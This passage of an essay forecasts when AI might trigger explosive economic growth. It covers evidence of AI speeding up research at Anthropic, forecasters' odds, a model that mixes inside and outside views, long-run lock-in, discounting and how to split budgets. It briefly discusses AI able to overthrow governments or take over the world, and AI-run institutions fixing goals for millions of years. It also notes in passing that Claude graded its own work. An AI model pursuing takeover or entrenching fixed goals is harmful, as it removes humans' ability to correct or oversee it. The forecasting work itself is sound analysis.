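So Claude was grading its own work, and a share of tasks does not translate directly into speed. If the tasks that Claude led had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast.

A small outside team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found a larger effect. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

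The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the team analyzed the test scores, and it falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the team found most informative.

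Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If the trend in Anthropic's figures continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Claude led almost none of the work before February 2026, so the trend is very short.

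Results like these have changed some forecasts quickly. On an earlier episode of the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040. In November 2026 he predicted superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030. Other forecasts from the same month come from a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), and from an interview summarized in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

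| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows AI down | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
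| Erdil | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |

Erdil is the sceptic in this group, but an even chance of full automation by 2040 would have seemed a bold forecast until recently. A 2025 podcast interview with Erdil and Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

### From capability to growth

None of these is a forecast of world output. The world economy kept growing at about 3 percent a year while AI produced all the results above. Mathematics is a particularly poor guide to growth because people spend almost nothing on proofs.

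The acceleration in AI research is more relevant, though it may not continue. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to include cases where AI only multiplies the speed of research or where the gains soon stop. A doubling of the pace at one company is consistent with either of those cases, and also with the start of an explosion.

Falling costs are a better reason to expect AI to affect the whole economy. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then use AI for the most expensive things it can do today, even if it never became more capable. But they add that many tasks may still need people and become bottlenecks. They also think AI progress might reach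 its natural limits by the end of the decade.

In the 2025 interview, Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, which took more than extra horsepower. Farming, transport, law and finance all changed at about the same time, and people moved to cities. If AI's effect on the economy depends on changes this broad, a capable AI in 2028 would not guarantee a different economy in 2036.

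Suppose that in 2030 a fully automated sector, including its own factories and power plants, makes up 1 percent of the world economy, and that the rest keeps growing by 3 percent a year. If the automated sector doubles every year, world growth passes 15 percent after about four years, in 2034. If it doubles every two years, this takes about twelve years, until 2042. An early arrival therefore depends heavily on how fast machines can build more machines, and a proof in mathematics provides little evidence about that.

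As in Davidson's estimate, we need to multiply a forecast about capability by the chance that fast growth follows in time. Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would lead to a singularity by 2036 half the time. Erdil's 20 percent then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an early arrival, and Kokotajlo's forecast adds at least 25. Slower routes would increase both figures.

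### Mixing the two views

An economist who trusts past growth but can't dismiss the evidence from AI could treat the outside view and the inside view as two models, either of which might be right. Each gets a weight, which is the economist's probability that it is the better guide. If *w* is the weight on the inside view, then

chance of a singularity = *w* × inside view's chance + (1 − *w*) × outside view's chance

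Suppose, purely for illustration, that the outside view gives a 1.5 percent chance by 2036 and 15 percent by 2100. The 2100 figure is close to what we get by counting past jumps per doubling of output. The 2036 figure is a little lower than a constant yearly chance would imply, because economic statistics show no clear sign of a takeoff.

The inside view gives 60 percent by 2036 and 85 percent by 2100. That is a bold view. It could come, for example, from an 80 percent chance that AI becomes capable enough in time and a 75 percent chance that growth then takes off by 2036. Suppose the economist gives it a weight of 20 percent:

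chance by 2036 = 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 13%

chance by 2100 = 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15% = 29%

The economist is 80 percent sure that the outside view is the better guide, yet gets a chance of early arrival almost nine times as high as the outside view's. The inside view contributes 12 of the 13 percentage points. Whether the outside view's chance by 2036 should be 1 or 2 percent therefore hardly affects the result. It matters far more whether the inside view deserves a weight of 20 percent, and whether its 60 percent is reasonable.

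### After a quiet decade

Suppose it is the end of 2036 and no singularity has begun. The inside view gave this outcome a 40 percent chance and the outside view gave it 98.5 percent, so the inside view now deserves less weight. Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.985) = 9%

The chance of a singularity in the rest of the century also changes within each view. The inside view has 40 points of probability left, 25 of them between 2036 and 2100, so its chance is now 62.5 percent. The outside view's chance is 13.7 percent. With the new weights, the combined chance of a singularity by 2100 is about 18 percent.

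| Starting weight on the inside view | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2100 | Weight after a quiet decade | Chance by 2100 after a quiet decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 18.5% | 2% | 15% |
| 20% | 13% | 29% | 9% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% | 50% | 29% | 28% |

The chance of an early arrival ranges from 4 to 31 percent, depending on the weight. The chance that a singularity begins between 2036 and 2100, seen from today, varies much less, at 14, 16 or 19 percent. Two economists who disagree strongly about AI could therefore give similar odds for the later period.

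A quiet decade would not prove that the 20 percent weight on the inside view was a mistake, because a quiet decade has an 87 percent chance under the mixture. If the inside view's yearly chance is constant until 2036, five quiet years would lower the weight only from 20 to 14 percent, so it could still be reasonable to take the inside view seriously in 2031.

The mixture also shows what it would take to accept MacAskill's side of the bet with Moll. With the same constant yearly chance, the inside view gives about 47 percent by the end of 2033. To reach the 20 percent needed to break even, the economist would have to give the inside view a weight of about 40 percent. (This is rough, since the bet is about American output per person.)

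Using only two models exaggerates how much we would learn from a quiet decade. Some people with an inside view expect AI to transform the economy later, as Erdil's date of 2040 suggests. Suppose half of the 20 percent weight goes to a slower inside view, with a 15 percent chance by 2036 and 80 percent by 2100. The chance by 2036 falls to 9 percent, while the chance by 2100 hardly changes, at 28.5 percent. After a quiet decade, the chance by 2100 is still 22 percent, because a quiet decade is likely under the slower view.

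### Why a small weight matters

Roodman made a similar point in the exchange with Garfinkel about the record of growth. A forecaster who expects stagnation but gives even a tiny weight to a model in which growth can explode will predict a much higher chance of extreme outcomes, which statisticians call a fat tail.

Suppose a conventional forecaster expects growth to average 2.5 percent a year until 2100, with uncertainty that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The chance that growth averages 10 percent or more is then about 1 in 30 trillion. Now suppose the forecaster gives a weight of 1 percent to another model, which gives growth that fast a 50 percent chance. The typical forecast hardly changes, but the chance of such fast growth rises to 1 in 200, almost all of it from the model that the forecaster considers 99 percent likely to be wrong.

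The correction is sensible, because nobody should be 30 trillion to one sure of anything about the economy of 2100. Roodman also notes that the average forecast of output becomes infinite, because his hyperbolic model allows infinite output. That seems less useful, since output can't be infinite. The argument also works for any extreme model, including one that predicts collapse, so a forecaster still needs some reason to give a model even a 1 percent chance of being right.

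Roodman uses the opposite labels from the example, calling the explosive model the outside view and the prediction of stagnation the conventional insider's view. The arithmetic is the same, but the difference shows how loosely people use the terms.

### How far should an outside view bind?

Some forecasters would object to giving the inside view any weight. Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, argues that nearly everyone who writes about a singularity imagines in detail how it might happen and forgets how quickly errors accumulate in such reasoning. Hanson instead looks at past jumps in growth and concludes that the next may already be overdue. Hanson warns that people who prefer inside views will call the next singularity an exception to the usual pattern, as they did internet companies in the 1990s.

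Later that year, Hanson debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in blog posts collected in a book. Both expected a dramatic change. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up, while Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve itself and surpass everyone else.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, accepts that the outside view, which predicts a new case from similar past ones, works well for problems like homework. If a student planned to finish each of the last three assignments ten days early but finished them only a day or two before the deadline, we should expect the same of the next one. But AI that improves itself differs from farming and industry at least as much as those differ from each other, so Yudkowsky sees no set of similar cases from which to predict it.

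Yudkowsky calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis", in which each side picks past cases that support its own forecast.

| Reference class | Who proposed it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier jumps in growth | Hanson | Another jump is perhaps overdue |
| The origin of life and the start of human design | Yudkowsky, to show how easy the game is | Change will be far greater than cautious people expect |
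| Beliefs that a new world is about to arrive | Another blogger | Nothing will happen, since all such beliefs have been wrong |

After the event, someone could claim that it had obviously belonged to whichever reference class matched the outcome. Yudkowsky suspects that people often choose a class to support a conclusion they have already reached, then use the label "outside view" to hide the reasoning behind their choice. He would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

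Hanson replied under the post that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments in many other posts, so it was unfair to describe one projection as an attempt to end the discussion. He agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and said the important question is how well the concepts in a forecast have worked before. Economists have used "growth rate" for a long time, while "self-improving intelligence" has hardly any record. This is a good reply, but a reliable concept can still give a poor forecast when there are only two or three past cases.

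One person can also get different forecasts from different reference classes. AI Impacts, a research group, summarizes Hanson's view that today's AI boom looks much like previous ones and that human-level AI is probably at least a century away. This does not contradict the claim that a jump in growth is overdue, because something other than AI could cause one. But someone who started from past AI booms would give a much lower chance of early arrival than someone who started from past jumps in growth.

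Some reference classes give even lower numbers. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky considers the objection that any given century is unlikely to be the most important one in history. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, so the starting probability for this one is at most 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky answers that this is clearly not an average century, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier ones combined. The reference class doesn't settle the question, but Karnofsky's revised starting probability is still only about 1 in 1,000, so other evidence has to raise it roughly a hundredfold to reach the probability he defends.

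In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) argues for dropping the term "outside view" by listing what people use it for: base rates, trend lines, expert surveys, market prices and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class, but says that all of them benefit from the good reputation reference classes gained in experiments.

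Kokotajlo also criticizes the common method of making an outside-view forecast and an inside-view forecast, then averaging them with weights chosen by intuition. The mixture above uses this method. Kokotajlo says neither forecasting tournaments nor Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for studying them, supports it.

The objection is a good reason not to treat 13 percent as a measurement, but the calculation is still useful for checking whether someone's beliefs fit together. Anyone who gives the inside view a 20 percent chance of being right, and agrees that it implies 60 percent by 2036, can't consistently put the chance of early arrival at 2 percent. They have to lower the 20 percent or the 60 percent, or raise the 2 percent.

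In a later review of the post, another reader argues that Kokotajlo goes too far, since people misuse many good concepts, and that it would be enough to ask what someone means by "outside view". A third reader still finds it useful to distinguish looking for patterns (the outside view) from looking for mechanisms (the inside view), but agrees that calling Hanson's sequence of jumps an outside view makes the argument sound stronger than it is.

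### Can insiders judge their own field?

Inside views also have weaknesses. People at AI companies work mostly on software, where AI is especially good, and they may assume that other work will change just as fast. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report for which Anthropic had surveyed its own staff. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

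People outside AI companies may see something quite different. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) quotes a reader who uses AI at work every day and reports that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel largely agrees about ordinary jobs. Current models lack basic abilities to learn, and Patel thinks it is wrong to expect them to automate all office work. This reply defends the forecast about AI research, but it also supports the view that economic growth could lag well behind AI capability.

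However, insiders have information that outsiders lack. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. In this case, cautious people who knew the field well guessed too low. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

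Earlier predictions of imminent AI have mostly been too optimistic. Armstrong and Sotala, who studied such predictions in 2012, cite Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that a machine would pass his test of conversation by 2000 and a 2011 forecast that AI would replace scientists within a decade. Neither came true on time. Someone who had trusted every confident inside view since the 1950s would have wrongly expected human-level AI many times.

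Karnofsky thinks people exaggerate how often there have been false alarms about human-level AI. Excitement was highest from 1956 to 1973, and after that few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

The failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they look, because whenever human-level AI arrives, every prediction of an earlier date will have failed. A long list of failures shows that clever people can easily persuade themselves that AI is close, but not that the people who believe it now are wrong, particularly when AI can already do things it couldn't do during earlier booms.

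In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10 percent, but even he was especially sceptical of forecasts that it would arrive very soon, because growth had not sped up, and it still hasn't.

### How much weight does the new evidence justify?

Suppose an economist gave the inside view a weight of 5 percent before 2026. To raise it to 20 percent, the economist would need evidence almost five times as likely under the inside view as under the outside view. To raise it to 50 percent, the economist would need evidence 19 times as likely.

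The results in mathematics probably don't meet the higher standard. Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to explode and still think double-digit growth is unlikely, so new proofs are little evidence against their view of growth. The acceleration at Anthropic is stronger evidence, because the inside view depends on AI speeding up its own development, but the evidence comes from one company and mostly from tasks with clear answers. Raising the weight from 5 percent to between 10 and 20 percent seems defensible. Raising it to 50 percent would require more confidence in the link between AI research and world output than the evidence supports. In the example, weights of 10 to 20 percent give a 7 to 13 percent chance of a singularity by 2036.

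Evidence from the physical economy could move the weight much further. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If robots then spread quickly through factories and building sites, and productivity surged with them, the surge would be hard to explain under the outside view. If such a surge were ten times as likely under the inside view as under the outside view, seeing it would raise a 20 percent weight on the inside view to 71 percent.

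## Would a singularity late in the century still matter?

With a weight of 10 to 20 percent on the inside view, more than half of the chance of a singularity by 2100 falls after 2036. Many people alive today would live through even a very late singularity, since a child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100, and 74 is about the average lifespan in the world today.

Some writers go further. They argue that the date affects how urgently people should prepare but hardly changes how much is at stake. The argument has three premises:

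1. A singularity would largely settle who or what shapes the long future.
2. Some of the outcome would be very hard to change afterwards, which is known as lock-in.
3. What people do beforehand can change the outcome.

If all three are true, a singularity in 2095 would matter as much as one in 2035. People would have much less reason to prepare for either if they could easily change the outcome afterwards, or could do nothing about it beforehand.

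### Sixty years on the scale of a galaxy

In *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 essay series on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI may well bring explosive growth and scientific progress before 2100. Humans would then stop being "the main force in world events". Whatever replaced them, perhaps AI with its own goals or people living as computer programs, could build stable civilizations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. He put the chance of AI this powerful at about 50 percent by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. He thinks it is very unclear whether the result would be good or bad, so he wants people to try to influence it.

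Karnofsky admits that all this sounds "wild" and that this kept him sceptical for years, but he thinks a much later date would sound just as wild. If the technology took another 500 years, or even 100,000, the difference would be less than one pixel on his chart of the galaxy's history. If a chart one metre wide covered 10 billion years, 100,000 years would take up a hundredth of a millimetre, and the 64 years from 2036 to 2100 about 6 billionths of a metre. He accepts that a later date makes the matter less urgent for people alive now.

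Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies means the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives. The estimate assumes that people could eventually settle the supercluster, with 10 billion of them around each of 10 trillion stars.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so whether people ever settle them matters far more than when. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, and Bostrom calculates that lowering it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the opportunity lasts a billion years, 1 percent of it is 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a delay from 2036 to 2100 loses only as much expected value as a 1 in 16 million increase in existential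 risk. If the extra decades reduced the risk by more than that, a late singularity would be better than an early one.

This result depends on counting the lives of people who may never exist. Bostrom also considers a "person-affecting" view, on which we have obligations only to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On that view, extinction is terrible mainly because it would cut short the lives of everyone alive by an average of about 40 years. Delay also becomes much worse, because people may die before they can benefit from the new technology. The date therefore matters a great deal on this view, since someone who is 40 now would be 114 in 2100.

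Bostrom's numbers are also about settling space, which is a much bigger change than a singularity. Ten years of 30 percent growth would not take anyone to another star. To apply his argument to a singularity, we need a reason to think that a decade of very fast growth would affect what happens millions of years later.

### What would a singularity settle?

Very fast growth could quickly change who holds power. If a country with 10 percent of world output grew by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, it would produce 53 percent of world output after ten years and 78 percent after 15. At 5 percent growth, its share would reach only 12 percent after ten years. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

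A lead in growth need not last. Britain industrialized first, but the American economy had overtaken Britain's by the end of the 19th century. The Industrial Revolution changed the world permanently, but Britain did not get to decide what came next. A singularity would determine the long-run future only if something kept others from catching up or later generations from changing course.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could make long-lasting institutions possible. Past governments have been short-lived, even when their rulers wanted them to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. Leaders died, foreign armies invaded, soldiers joined rebellions, and new technology spread new ideas. An institution run by AI systems would have fewer of these problems, because the systems would not grow old and their makers could design them to stay loyal.

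Such an institution could also preserve its goals almost perfectly by keeping many copies of them. Suppose that each copy of an instruction has a 1 percent chance of damage between one yearly check and the next. If the institution keeps 11 copies in different places and restores the majority version at each check, the chance of losing the instruction in any year is about 1 in 2 billion. Over a million years it is still only about 0.04 percent. (This assumes that damage to one copy doesn't make damage to the others more likely.)

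Finnveden and colleagues conclude that AI-based institutions could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, though they don't predict that this will happen. Such an institution would need AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, developers who can reliably give that AI the goals they want, and enough power to defeat any rival. The researchers are least sure about gradual changes in values, since an AI system that keeps learning might come to want something else. One remedy is to consult a fresh copy of the original system before important decisions.

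History suggests that removing one source of change would not be enough for lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators fall for other reasons, and technology would have to deal with nearly all of them at once.

Competition may be the hardest one to remove, as Karnofsky concedes in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*. Even a government with complete control at home could face an attack from abroad. Karnofsky suggests that this threat might end if the first country to develop the new AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology, if the major powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack. He is far from confident in any of this.

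Both essays also point out that a society has many chances to lock something in, and may not be able to undo it once it does. If the chance were 1 percent per century, lock-in would be 63 percent likely within 10,000 years. This is a good reason to expect lock-in eventually, but it doesn't show that lock-in would come with a singularity this century rather than thousands of years later.

The case for lock-in also depends on AI, not on economic growth. Erdil gave a 35 percent chance that something other than AI will cause the next jump in growth, if it comes within a hundred years. A singularity driven by a new source of energy, for example, might make everyone rich without giving anyone a way to preserve their values forever.

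Karnofsky thinks most of the argument holds without lock-in, because this century could still be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something else. That seems right, but the stakes would be much smaller. They would depend on how long the effects lasted, and the comparison with billions of years would no longer be justified.

### Is a life in 2100 worth less than a life today?

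Economists usually discount future benefits, which means reducing their value by some percentage for each year of delay. At a yearly rate *d*, a benefit that arrives in *n* years counts for 1 / (1 + *d*)^*n* as much as the same benefit today.

| Discount rate | Value today of a benefit in 2036 | Value today of a benefit in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 93% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% |
| 2% | 82% | 23% |
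| 5% | 61% | 2.7% |

At a discount rate of 2 percent, a late singularity loses most of its importance, and the distant future counts for almost nothing. A benefit that began in 2100 and came every year forever would be worth only about 12 times one year's benefit today. Whether that makes sense depends on the reason for discounting, and some reasons apply to money but not to lives.

One reason to value future money less is that people can invest what they have now. At 2 percent interest, $100 grows to $433 by 2100, so nobody should pay $100 today for a promise of $100 then. People can't invest years of life this way. If a charity could use the same money to save one life now or four in 2100, it might still wait, but it would be counting all the lives equally.

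Another reason is that people will probably be richer. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, people in 2100 will be more than four times as rich, and an extra dollar will matter less to them. But being rich doesn't make pain hurt less or reduce the number of years a person loses by dying early.

Many people are also impatient and prefer good things sooner. That preference is hard to defend when the benefits go to other people, though it may be sensible in planning one's own life. A planner in 1952 who used a discount rate of 2 percent a year would have valued the life of someone living today at less than a quarter of a life then. Bostrom notes that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, commonly reject this kind of discounting for moral goods.

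The chance that a future benefit never arrives is a reason to discount lives as well as money. If humanity had a 0.1 percent chance of dying out each year, a benefit in 2100 would count for 93 percent of one today. Discount rates of 2 to 5 percent mostly reflect interest, rising incomes and impatience, so they are much too high for lives unless that chance is very large.

### Will anything we do now still matter?

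That risk may well be large. *Longtermism* is the view that what we should do today depends mainly on how it might affect the very distant future. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tests it by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Spent on public health in poor countries, the money buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spent on preventing human extinction, it raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. (Tarsney assumes, very cautiously, that all the world's work for a thousand years could raise that chance by only one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that work.)

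Even a successful effort will not matter forever. A later catastrophe might wipe out humanity anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved in its place. Let *r* be the expected number of such events per year. The chance that today's effort still makes a difference *t* years into the distant future is *e*^(−*rt*), so *r* works like a discount rate that comes entirely from uncertainty. If people stay on earth and go on producing 6 billion years of healthy life each year, the expected benefit is approximately

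(2 × 10^−14 × 6 billion) / *r*

This equals 10,000 years of healthy life when *r* is 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. Preventing extinction is the better use of the money only if such events are rarer than that. If people settle other stars, much more is at stake, so the events need only be rarer than about one every 7,400 years.

The answer depends heavily on guesses. Tarsney also considers a case in which $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion and the solar system supports 100 times as much well-being as today. The limit is then about one event every 170 years, even if nobody leaves the solar system.

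Tarsney replies that we should average over our uncertainty about *r* instead of choosing one value. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, another 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is at most one in a million. Those two chances alone make preventing extinction at least 47 times as valuable as public health. But the result then depends on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and Tarsney thinks it reasonable to be uneasy about that. Someone who refuses to make decisions on this basis can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion.

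Lock-in would change this calculation. Tarsney suspects that the effects of reforming institutions and values fade faster than those of efforts to prevent extinction, because later generations can easily undo reforms. Undoing them would no longer be easy if AI could preserve institutions for millions of years. The case for trying to improve institutions and values therefore depends on AI having this ability, which is the least certain premise of the argument.

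Tarsney's calculation counts only benefits that come more than a thousand years from now, but influence can also fade within a lifetime. If work done today loses 2 percent of its influence each year, 82 percent remains in 2036 and 22 percent in 2100. The best reason to think the date matters is that we probably have less influence over what happens in 2095 than in 2035, even if the stakes are the same.

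### Does a dangerous future make safety less valuable?

People who worry about extinction usually think that a higher risk makes it more important to reduce the risk. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that a high risk can have the opposite effect if it continues after this century. Suppose that every century is worth *v* and has the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

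*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

The whole future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, but almost 1,000 if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent. Humanity is 2 percentage points more likely to survive, and survival is worth this century plus the four expected after it. The gain is 2 percent of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk had been 2 percent, cutting it by a tenth would also have gained a tenth of a century, because the smaller cut would have protected a longer future. In this model, eliminating this century's risk is never worth more than one century.

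The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", an unusually dangerous period that will end if we survive it. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by 10 percent, assuming this is true and the risk is 20 percent per century until the danger passes.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
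| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

Reducing risk now is enormously valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the risk then becomes very low. Thorstad doubts this, partly because people who think the risk is high usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. He leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single actor able to manage the risks. That is close to the lock-in that Finnveden and colleagues describe, so this reply to Thorstad also depends on lock-in. Lock-in could also do great harm, since a world safe from extinction could still have terrible rulers.

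Even if Thorstad is right, reducing the risk could be very worthwhile. With a constant risk of 20 percent per century, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point gains a twentieth of a century, or five years of life for all of humanity. That is less than Bostrom's 10 million years, but it would still justify a great deal of work that had a reasonable chance of success.

### Why would this century be special?

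The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", when our choices will decide whether humanity survives. MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that this is probably false. He judges a period's influence by how much good someone could do by spending money directly at that time, rather than investing it for later. "Investing" here includes persuading more people to help.

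*The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) explains one of MacAskill's arguments, which is based on base rates. If a vast number of people will ever live, and we treat ourselves as a random sample of them, we are very unlikely to be the most influential. For example, if civilization lasts for a million centuries, each century starts with a 1 in a million chance of being the most influential. Raising that to 10 percent would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 110,000 to 1. MacAskill also argues that because people have gained knowledge and opportunities over time, we should expect future people to have more influence than we do.

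Mogensen criticizes both arguments and finds important ambiguities in MacAskill's definition of influence. The base rate also looks different given that today's growth can last a few thousand years at most, which already makes this period unusual. According to *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a discussion of the paper, MacAskill accepts some of this but says it shows only that the most important time may come in the next few thousand years. If that period is 3,000 years long and every century in it is equally likely, this century's chance is about 3 percent. Raising that to 10 percent would take evidence favoring this century by only about 3 to 1, a much easier standard to meet.

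If a singularity has a 20 to 30 percent chance of beginning by 2100, and preparing would help, that may be enough to justify the work, whether or not this century is the most influential of all. A town can have good reason to build a flood wall even if a bigger flood may come in 500 years. MacAskill's argument gives people a reason to save some money for later, but savings would be of little use if a singularity made its results permanent before anyone spent them.

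### Planning for many dates at once

If late arrivals matter and early ones are possible, people have to prepare for both. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, argues that we should spread our expectations about AI over a broad range of dates, rather than expect it soon or late, because experts disagree so much. Ord's forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. The median date is 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away. Doubling the pace of progress would not by itself be a singularity, so these dates are not forecasts of explosive growth.

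A median doesn't show how uncertain such forecasts are. Ord cites Kokotajlo's then-current forecast, which implied a 28 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for later. Planning only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore a 65 percent chance that it arrives at another time.

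Ord also warns officials against choosing whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't ignore it just because it probably won't erupt. Waiting for certainty is no better, since by then there may only be time for a hasty response.

Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to do much more to hedge against the early arrival of transformative AI, because the world would be least prepared for it then. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have focused too much on early arrival and neglected projects that take five years or more. Founding a research field, training students or writing a book can be worth more than quick projects if there is time. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps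 about 80 percent of its expected value.

Some evidence suggests that slow projects can grow. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much of their income to effective charities, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. Ord recalls that AI governance was an unfamiliar idea ten years ago and now has hundreds of specialists. These successes show that a small start can lead to much more work later, but they don't yet show that the work will change what happens in a singularity.

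A long wait would also change which plans are useful. Ord notes that by 2035 other companies and countries may lead in AI, and public opinion may be very different. Plans for a late arrival should therefore depend less on who is in charge today.

### How much of today's effort should go to an early arrival?

A 10 percent chance that a singularity comes early can justify spending much more than 10 percent of this decade's money on preparing for it. Suppose a foundation can spend $100 million this decade and $400 million over the following four, and that a singularity has a 10 percent chance of coming at the end of this decade and a 90 percent chance of coming around 2075. For simplicity, assume that preparing for one date doesn't help with the other, and that each doubling of the money spent on a date adds the same amount of benefit. The foundation then gets the most expected benefit by spending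 $50 million, half of this decade's money, on the early date.

The best plan is then to divide the total in proportion to the probabilities. A 10 percent chance of an early singularity gets $50 million of the $500 million, which is half of the present budget. The foundation has to spend all of that this decade, before an early singularity would arrive. If the later singularity might never come, the early one should get a larger share. With a 10 percent chance of an early singularity and a 15 percent chance of a late one, the early one would get 40 percent of the total, or $200 million, which is twice what the foundation can spend this decade.

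This calculation treats a dollar spent now on the late arrival as equal to a dollar spent on it later. But a dollar spent now could be worth more, if it starts a field that keeps growing, or less, if its effects fade. If a dollar now is worth *k* later dollars, and the chances of an early and a late arrival are again 10 and 90 percent, the early arrival should get 10 + 40/*k* percent of this decade's budget.

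| What a dollar spent now on the late arrival is worth | Share of this decade's budget for the early arrival |
|---|---|
| 0.5 later dollars | 90% |
| 1 later dollar | 50% |
| 2 later dollars | 30% |
| 5 later dollars | 18% |
| 10 later dollars | 14% |

In this example, the early share never falls below 10 percent, but it could if people can do little before an early arrival. A new safety institute that needs 15 years to train its staff, for instance, should not count as preparation for 2036. If money spent on the early arrival achieves only a tenth as much as the same money spent on the late one, the early share with *k* at 1 falls from 50 percent to about 5 percent.

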